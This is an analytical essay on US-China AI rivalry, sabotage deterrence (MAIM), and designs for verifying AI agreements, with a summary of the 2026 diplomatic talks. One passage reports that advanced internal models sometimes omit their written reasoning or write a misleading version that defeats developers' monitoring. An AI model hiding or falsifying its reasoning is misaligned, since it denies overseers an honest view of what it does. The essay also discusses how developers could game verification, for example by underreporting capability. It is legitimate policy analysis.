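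*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 24 November, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of the evidence was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

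A Chinese analyst who relied on public tests would therefore have underestimated the American companies until they chose to show their results or their employees talked. Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race includes this lag, during which a firm can pull ahead unseen. The lag could grow, since people at both companies are debating whether to keep their best future models for internal use. If the companies do, rivals would lose their most reliable source of information for reasons unrelated to them.

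Even a spy inside the laboratory who stole every test result might not learn exactly what a model can do, because the developer is uncertain too. Developers used to monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models wrote out before answering. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes leave this reasoning out or write a misleading version of it.

Leaks can reveal information about both Chinese and American AI programs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, discussed his company's computing resources and the quality of Huawei's hardware. The newsletter could compare his claims with technical papers and supply-chain data, which outsiders cannot do with most rumors. American laboratories are probably easier to spy on than Chinese ones. In AI Frontiers'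 *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that American laboratories have lax security and that the Chinese government faces few legal restraints when it hunts for spies at home.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One prominent proposal depends on rivals seeing each other's AI programs clearly. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let another win a race to superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. A government that expected a rival to build it first would fear for its survival, whether the rival controlled the AI or lost control of it. It would therefore sabotage the rival's project, perhaps first by secretly spoiling a training run and in the end by destroying data centers.

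If both sides expect this, neither should gain by trying to dominate. The three authors named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja single out "intelligence recursion" as worth deterring. In intelligence recursion, AI systems do research fully autonomously and design their successors with little human oversight.

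The threat of sabotage can work only if the rival knows what would trigger it and the threatening state can tell when that has happened. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists monitorable, clearly communicated red lines among the requirements, along with the ability and will to carry out the sabotage. It leaves open how states could monitor each other's AI work.

### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

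Arnold doubts that rivals can observe each other's AI programs well enough to judge their progress. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, conclude that the rival was racing ahead, and attack a harmless project. It might also watch the chips carefully and miss a new algorithm that made them far more productive. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and its success surprised senior officials in Washington. Research divided among many laboratories is even harder to follow, and a state that expects sabotage has reason to spread false information about its progress.

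A hypothetical calculation shows how missed breakaways and false alarms interact. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 percent chance that a rival is about to break away, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 90 percent of those cases but also in 5 percent of ordinary years. Only 27 percent of their alarms would be correct. If leaders think missing a real breakaway would be 20 times as bad as sabotaging a harmless project, it makes sense for them to attack whenever the probability of a breakaway is above about 5 percent. They would therefore act on every alarm, and most of their attacks would be mistakes. The chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be about 40 percent.

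Fear of the worst outcome makes a badly informed government less cautious. If better monitoring cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, 79 percent of alarms would be correct, and mistaken attacks would be a tenth as common.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, because governments would be tempted to attack on bad information. They add that MAIM provides agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and verification. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but a declared policy of sabotage gives a rival a stronger reason to hide its work, which makes false alarms and missed breakthroughs more likely.

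Some analysts say that most projections allow months to years between the start of recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, enough time for a rival to disrupt the process. But the rival can use that time only if it notices the start. A company could hand its research over to AI systems in existing data centers, so satellite images would show no new construction, and the evidence would be inside the company.

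They also deny that red lines must be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. The example gives this view limited support, because everyone would know if the grid went down. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that mutual assured destruction had the clear red line of a nuclear attack. A vague threat causes fewer problems when the forbidden act is obvious than when analysts have to infer it from hiring, electricity use and rumors.

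In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects to MAIM as a whole. He argues that it inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's inability to disarm the other. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, so that no single moment would justify an attack, and warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." He proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, try to learn as much as possible about them, and make their own more resilient by hiding, dispersing and defending them.

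Hiding a program from attackers also hides it from a nervous rival who wants to know how far it has advanced, so if both countries followed Mazarr's advice, each would have more trouble learning about the other. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the opposite drawback, since their system keeps projects "visible and vulnerable" to each other.

### What the watcher could attack

| What the watcher sees | What it helps verify | What it helps attack |
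|---|---|---|
| Data centers | The size and growth of a rival's compute | The sites, which cannot move |
| Chip shipments | Whether export controls work | Suppliers and shipping routes, but few particular sites |
| Released models | What the rival could do at the time of release | Very little beyond the flaws of the models themselves |
| Internal models, algorithms and staff | Whether a breakthrough is near | Training runs, if the watcher can also get into the network |

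Data centers are easy to count and to strike. Exchanging images a month late would protect mobile launchers but not data centers, because a data center takes about two years to build and then stays in one place.

An attacker trying to cripple a rival's entire AI industry would face too many targets. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, only around 5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Stopping one training run would require far fewer strikes, but the attacker would need to know which building it was in, which satellites don't show. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site.

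Algorithms are harder to observe than data centers. A new training method may fit in a few pages, so rivals cannot count such methods by satellite or bomb them as they could data centers, but anyone who sees a method can copy it.

### Hidden deterrent or weapons factory

Exposing a weapons factory is usually less dangerous than exposing a hidden deterrent, and it can reassure a rival who feared the factory was larger. Whether an AI program is more like the factory or the deterrent depends on what its owner would lose if someone destroyed it tomorrow.

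AI data centers today are more like missile factories than missiles. No government is publicly known to rely on them to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so a country could still retaliate with its missiles and submarines even if a rival knew where all its data centers were. Data centers also matter mainly for what they will produce, and their size gives a rival some warning. The images of Horinger are the kind of evidence that ended American fears of a missile gap.

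The same records that reassure Washington may alarm Beijing, because they show the United States with nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China with a tenth. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how fear of American dominance might lead a rival to start a preventive war. Scholars' views on the likelihood of such a war range from very unlikely to probable. The rival would have to believe that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Doubt about any of these makes war less attractive.

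Suppose Chinese leaders put the chances of these three claims at 30, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. Multiplied together, these give a 6 percent chance of the danger they fear. If leaked test results convinced them that the United States was certainly on course, their estimate would double to 12 percent, even though American intentions had not changed. Evidence that the lead was small would lower their estimate.

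Evidence about intentions would also help, but it is hard to provide. Patell and Guest point out that a promise made now may not bind a government that later becomes far more powerful or has different leaders. Private ownership of the strongest models might not reassure Beijing either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a British-based laboratory owned by an American company, as an extension of American state power.

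The comparison with a hidden deterrent would fit better if armed forces came to depend on AI to defend their networks, find submarines or direct their weapons. Losing a few large sites might then leave a country helpless, and in a crisis it would have to use its systems early or risk losing them. Even before that, a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to finish quickly. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that a side able to reach superintelligence before an attack could prevent it altogether.

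Neither comparison covers what would happen after an attack, and nobody has established what a country would do if a rival wrecked its data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need retaliation, and liken it to American action to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States, China and Russia all have them. A sabotaged country would still have its entire nuclear arsenal and would have to choose a response without any precedent, and the attacker would have to guess what that response would be.

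Unlike an American satellite that photographed a Soviet missile, a spy who obtains a rival's algorithm to judge how dangerous it is also acquires a copy. The observed state cannot tell whether the spy wanted to assess the algorithm or steal it, and the spy's own government may not have decided. Arnold warns that such spying could speed up the race it was meant to monitor. The owner can also store copies of a finished model elsewhere, so destroying the data center that trained it may come too late.

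Finally, information about AI goes out of date much faster than a count of missile silos. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute in the chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A government that relied on last year's sales figures would underestimate this year's by more than half, even if the older figures were accurate. Better algorithms can also increase what a rival gets from the same chips, without any new buildings to observe.

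## Designs and first steps for agreed monitoring of AI

Satellites and customs records cannot show a government what a rival's chips are computing, and tests of the rival's released models cannot show how capable its unreleased models are. The government needs the rival's consent to learn either, and the rival will first ask what else the monitoring would reveal.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western scholars, examine how to turn a broad goal into a claim that somebody can check. An inspector cannot check a promise to develop AI safely, but might be able to check that the chips in a certain building ran no training job above a stated size in March. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that promotes international dialogue on AI safety, published the paper on 24 November.

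The paper describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Roughly, oversight relies on people with access, proofs rely on calculations whose results an outsider can check, and infrastructure means the chips and data centers.

### Auditors and inspectors

An auditor reads a developer's records, questions its staff and tests its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) grades such audits on four levels. The lowest is an audit of a system within a fixed period. The highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors, and current assessments of AI companies fall well short of that level. A national regulator can often manage with less, because a domestic company seldom has its own government helping it hide a project, but a rival government checking the same company has to assume that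 it does.

This level of access exposes nearly everything, since an auditor can memorize a new training method. Employees can supply some of the same evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside audit trails and checks built into hardware, and says that developers' own reports cannot replace outside verification. But a foreign government could not rely much on whistleblowers in a country that treats talking to foreign inspectors as espionage.

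It also isn't obvious which Chinese office would receive American auditors or send its own, because China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

### Proofs that reveal only the answer

Cryptography can be used to check a claim without seeing the data behind it. As the national security site Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. In practice, a developer would first give the verifier a digital fingerprint of its training records. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the records, but changing them later would produce a different fingerprint. The developer would then run a program that, for example, adds up the computing used, and hand over the total with the proof.

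Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true in principle, but such proofs can take far more computing than the work they verify, which makes them impractical for a whole frontier training run.

Rerunning a sample of the work takes less computing. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments and fingerprints the model at the end of each. A verifier picks 60 segments at random and watches the developer run them again. If the developer faked 500 segments, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one fake, and the reruns take 0.6 percent of the original computing. If the developer faked only one, the chance drops to 0.6 percent, so the method suits large violations. To keep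 the verifier from seeing the model, the two sides could do the reruns on shared equipment, in a sealed room that both have inspected and that releases only a yes-or-no result.

All these methods cover only the records that the developer chose to fingerprint, so a company with a second set of computers could pass every test on the first set.

### Monitoring built into chips and data centers

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a second, secure processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, to track what the chip computes. Depending on the agreement, this processor would either only supply evidence that the owner is complying or block forbidden computations, following rules that the parties could update with cryptographic signatures.

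The blocking version creates a new weapon, because whoever controls the signatures could shut down a rival's AI. Requiring both governments to sign every update would remove most of that danger, but it would also let either government veto a change to the rules when the technology advanced.

Some checks, such as confirming a chip's location, reveal very little else. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and receives its reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur had not moved to Beijing, without revealing what the chip was doing.

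Even this requires the owner to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location checks on exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden ways to track or disable them. Nvidia denied that they did. Guarantees on chips will meet the same distrust unless both sides can examine how the chips are designed and made.

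Chips already in use also lack such a processor. If all new chips had one from a given date, and sales kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the older chips would still make up 40 percent of the world's computing power after one year and 16 percent after two.

Separate devices attached to existing data centers would avoid that delay. For example, a device on the cable between groups of chips could confirm that the link is slow without reading the data it carries. With slow links, a company could serve customers but would find it very hard to train a large model across the groups, because training requires the chips to combine their results repeatedly. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second link. The same link could carry some 20,000 thousand-word answers to customers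 every second. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives an example of this sort of narrow claim, that a set of chips served users and did not train models.

The distinction is getting harder to draw. Developers can compress the data that chips exchange. They also increasingly use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which looks from outside like serving customers.

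*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances, and could be ready to verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Neither the United States nor China has publicly committed to such an effort.

### A draft treaty and the problem of small clusters

The most detailed and strictest draft agreement comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than companies already use for their leading models, and require monitoring of smaller ones. States would have to move any cluster more powerful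 than 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities, and inspectors could investigate suspected undeclared ones.

Enforcing a limit this low is hard because the forbidden project can be small. Suppose each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in six months would take about 13,000 chips and 22 megawatts of power. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time would take about 130 chips, which fit in a few racks. Analysts using satellite images already miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

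*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines when enforcement stops being feasible as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. It divides the problem into keeping known chips from escaping the control regime, preventing anyone from acquiring new ones outside it, and detecting hidden capacity. Better algorithms make all three tasks harder. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, then in about four years a project that needs 13,000 chips today will need 130.

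The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared organizations or chips. Research limits have the most severe trade-off between transparency and security of any limits proposed so far, because an inspector who can recognize a forbidden algorithm can also copy it.

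Gathering chips into declared facilities makes them easy to count, but it also puts nearly all of a country's AI computing in places its rival knows. An attacker might then face a few dozen sites instead of hundreds.

| Design | What it measures | What leaks | Whom the parties must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and inspections | Records, staff accounts, behavior of models | Methods, and anything else an auditor remembers | The auditors and their employer | Companies accept limited audits, but rival states have not tried them |
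| Cryptographic proofs and sampled reruns | Whether declared records fit a claim | Little beyond the answer | Whoever wrote the program, and the completeness of the records | Works on small computations |
| Guarantees on chips | Use, and perhaps location, of each chip | Patterns of use; signing keys could permit a shutdown | Chip designers, factories, holders of the keys | Research stage |
| Devices on data center cables | Traffic between chips | Size and timing of jobs | The builders of the devices | Early research |
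| Training limits with chip tracking | Number and use of chips | Location and layout of most computing | Inspectors, and intelligence agencies that look for hidden chips | Counting is possible now; finding small hidden clusters is not |

### Counting chips at declared sites

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but the monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side is tempted to attack. One simple proposal to test against both requirements is for each government to list its large AI data centers and the number of chips in each, and let the other visit them to check.

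Checking declared chips is easy. If a site declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing, inspectors who check the serial numbers of 300 chosen at random have about a 95 percent chance of noticing. But inspectors cannot tell whether the list is complete. It might leave out smuggled chips, for example. How much this matters to the agreement depends on the size of the forbidden project. A secret site with 500,000 chips would draw about 870 megawatts, and satellites would very probably find it. Chip counts and satellites together could therefore support a limit on the largest clusters, though not one as low as the draft treaty's.

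Smuggled chips are another problem, because a Chinese company that declared them would be admitting that it or its suppliers broke American law. Without an amnesty, companies with more smuggled chips would have more reason to leave them off the list.

The security requirement is easier to meet. Anyone can already see where the big data centers are, and a chip count would improve only modestly on public estimates, so an attacker with missiles would gain little. A saboteur would learn more from an inspection visit than from the count, because a visitor would see where the power comes in and which network equipment protects the building. The two sides could reduce this risk with jointly designed equipment, such as a scanner that reads a serial number and shows only whether it is on the list. Covers could hide everything else, as they did when American and Russian inspectors counted warheads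 on missiles. A government could also declare only that a site has fewer than, say, 200,000 chips. Delaying disclosure would not help, since data centers stay where they are.

Washington would learn more from a count than Beijing would, because Beijing already knows it is far behind. Beijing would gain if the count came with a limit on American computing or looser American export controls. Washington, however, kept export controls out of the talks.

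### Sharing test results

Governments could instead exchange information about what their models can do. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests an exchange on testing protocols and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Sharing methods reveals less than sharing results. If American testers describe how they check whether a model will help build a weapon, Chinese testers can run the same check on their own models without learning how American models scored. Sharing methods still carries some risk, because a detailed test of hacking skill can also be used to train a model to hack.

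Sharing test results would reveal more to a rival. Some results would be reassuring, such as evidence that neither side's models can yet run an AI laboratory without people. Others would help a competitor, especially if they showed which change in training had raised a score. A saboteur could use a list of the situations in which a model fails. A government may also be alarmed to learn how far ahead its rival is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, danger was highest when bitter rivals knew they were nearly equal in capability.

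*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that the talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably become more cautious and send people who knew little.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, however, argues that publishing general technical measurements of the industry would hardly change the balance, because leading companies in both countries probably already understand them. This is plausible for averages across many companies, but much less so for measurements of one laboratory's best unreleased model.

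A testing body could run an agreed test and report only whether the model passed a danger threshold, which would reveal less than a score from 0 to 100. But monthly tests would still show the rival when the model crossed the threshold, which is when a frightened government is most likely to act.

Delay would protect commercial secrets, but results that are half a year old would understate the rival's strength.

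The larger problem is that a developer can submit a weak model for testing. Chip records from the other proposal can help testers notice this. If records from a counted site show 10²⁷ operations of training and the submitted model accounts for only a fifth of them, the testers know to ask about the rest. There may be an innocent explanation, since laboratories spend much of their computing on experiments.

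### Perplexity as a yardstick

Any threshold needs a measure of capability. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people, and go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favors.

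To calculate it, testers give the model a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and note the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

If the model gave the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, its perplexity is the cube root of 128, or about 5. This means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

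Perplexity has advantages for an agreement between rivals. It is a single number, developers can report it without revealing how they trained the model, and anyone can repeat the measurement on new text. The text has to be new because a model that has memorized it will score unrealistically well.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming or mathematics without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

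Cheating is a worse problem for a limit than for a contest, because a developer evading a limit only has to make a model look worse than it is, which is easier than making it look better to win a contest. For example, a developer could cut every probability by a fifth and spread the freed probability over unlikely tokens. This would worsen a perplexity of 5 to about 6.25 without changing the model's most likely token.

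Kaplan's objections seem to rule out using perplexity alone between rivals who expect each other to cheat. Companies that can examine each other's methods may still find it useful for comparing large training runs. By publishing the figures, Anthropic showed that a company can accept the drawbacks of giving its competitors this number.

### Restraint by the country in the lead

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. This is hard to dispute when the rivals are evenly matched, but a clear leader has more freedom to show restraint first. If American laboratories were nine months ahead, they could pause for three months and still lead, and the United States would learn something from Beijing's response.

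IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, so that leaders can choose this option if they want it.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, prefers "AI safety in parallel." In this approach, which he considers modest, each country works on its own safeguards and the two share what they learn without having to verify each other. Because neither side has to admit inspectors, the approach avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, but it also gives neither side evidence that the other has slowed down.

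Restraint convinces a rival when a country gives something up and the rival can see it. The United States could open one large data center to Chinese inspectors before asking for access in return, or require its companies by law to publish the amount of computing used in every training run above a certain size. A law is harder to reverse than a promise made in a speech, which partly answers Patell and Guest's worry that a promise may not bind a later government.

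The form of a limit also affects which country it favors. A cap on the capability of new models would constrain the leader first, because the follower is further from reaching it. A cap on chips in proportion to each country's current stock would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would be unlikely to see it as restraint.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

At their Beijing summit in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety. The first exchange took place in New York in September, alongside trade consultations. China's state news agency called the AI exchange candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026). At the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026)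 reports that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text. The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

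The American version is the same in substance but uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI." Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent described a dialogue in Shenzhen in which the United States and China would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

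Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the main result on AI, an agreement that Bessent described in a television interview.

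Bessent gave two descriptions of the agreement: that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The second leaves out smaller actions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) mentions a broader agreement on guardrails, but a phrase from a news aggregator is weak evidence of a commitment between governments.

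The other side could not check anything in either version. An outsider cannot see whether an officer approved a strike, let alone whether the officer thought about it or pressed a button within two seconds.

### Notification and verification

An incident channel lets a government notify its rival of something, but the rival has to take the message on trust. Verification would let the rival check whether the message is true. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Both steps were worth taking even though neither allowed inspections.

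AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. A notification that the system had acted without orders could prevent a war.

A country that attacked deliberately could also claim that the attack was an accident. Suppose American officials think a cyberattack from China is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. Suppose also that China would admit a real accident 90 percent of the time and would falsely claim an accident after half of deliberate attacks. China's claim would then raise the chance of an accident only from 50 to 64 percent. Dong proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. If these records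 cut the rate of successful false claims from 50 to 5 percent, the same claim would raise the chance of an accident to 95 percent. The records could stay sealed until an incident, which would limit what they revealed.

Even plain notification needs rules that do not exist yet. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November agenda by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, raises the questions of which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. It also calls for the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk.

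### Doubters in both countries

Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times before the September summit thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. They were partly right. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts list the new restrictions among the strains on the détente.

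Americans also have doubts about China. Bessent himself said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American accusations of technology theft and competition over the best models hinder cooperation, although the experts it cites see room for it on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advises readers not to rule it out either.

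Both sets of doubts are reasonable, and both are about motives, which no monitoring device can measure, but a device could limit how much depends on motives. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) finds that research on verification is well suited to joint work between rivals. Engineers from both countries could build a chip counter or a sealed testing room together and then try to defeat it. Each side would learn something about how to cheat the equipment, but neither would have to show the other a data center or a model during the work.
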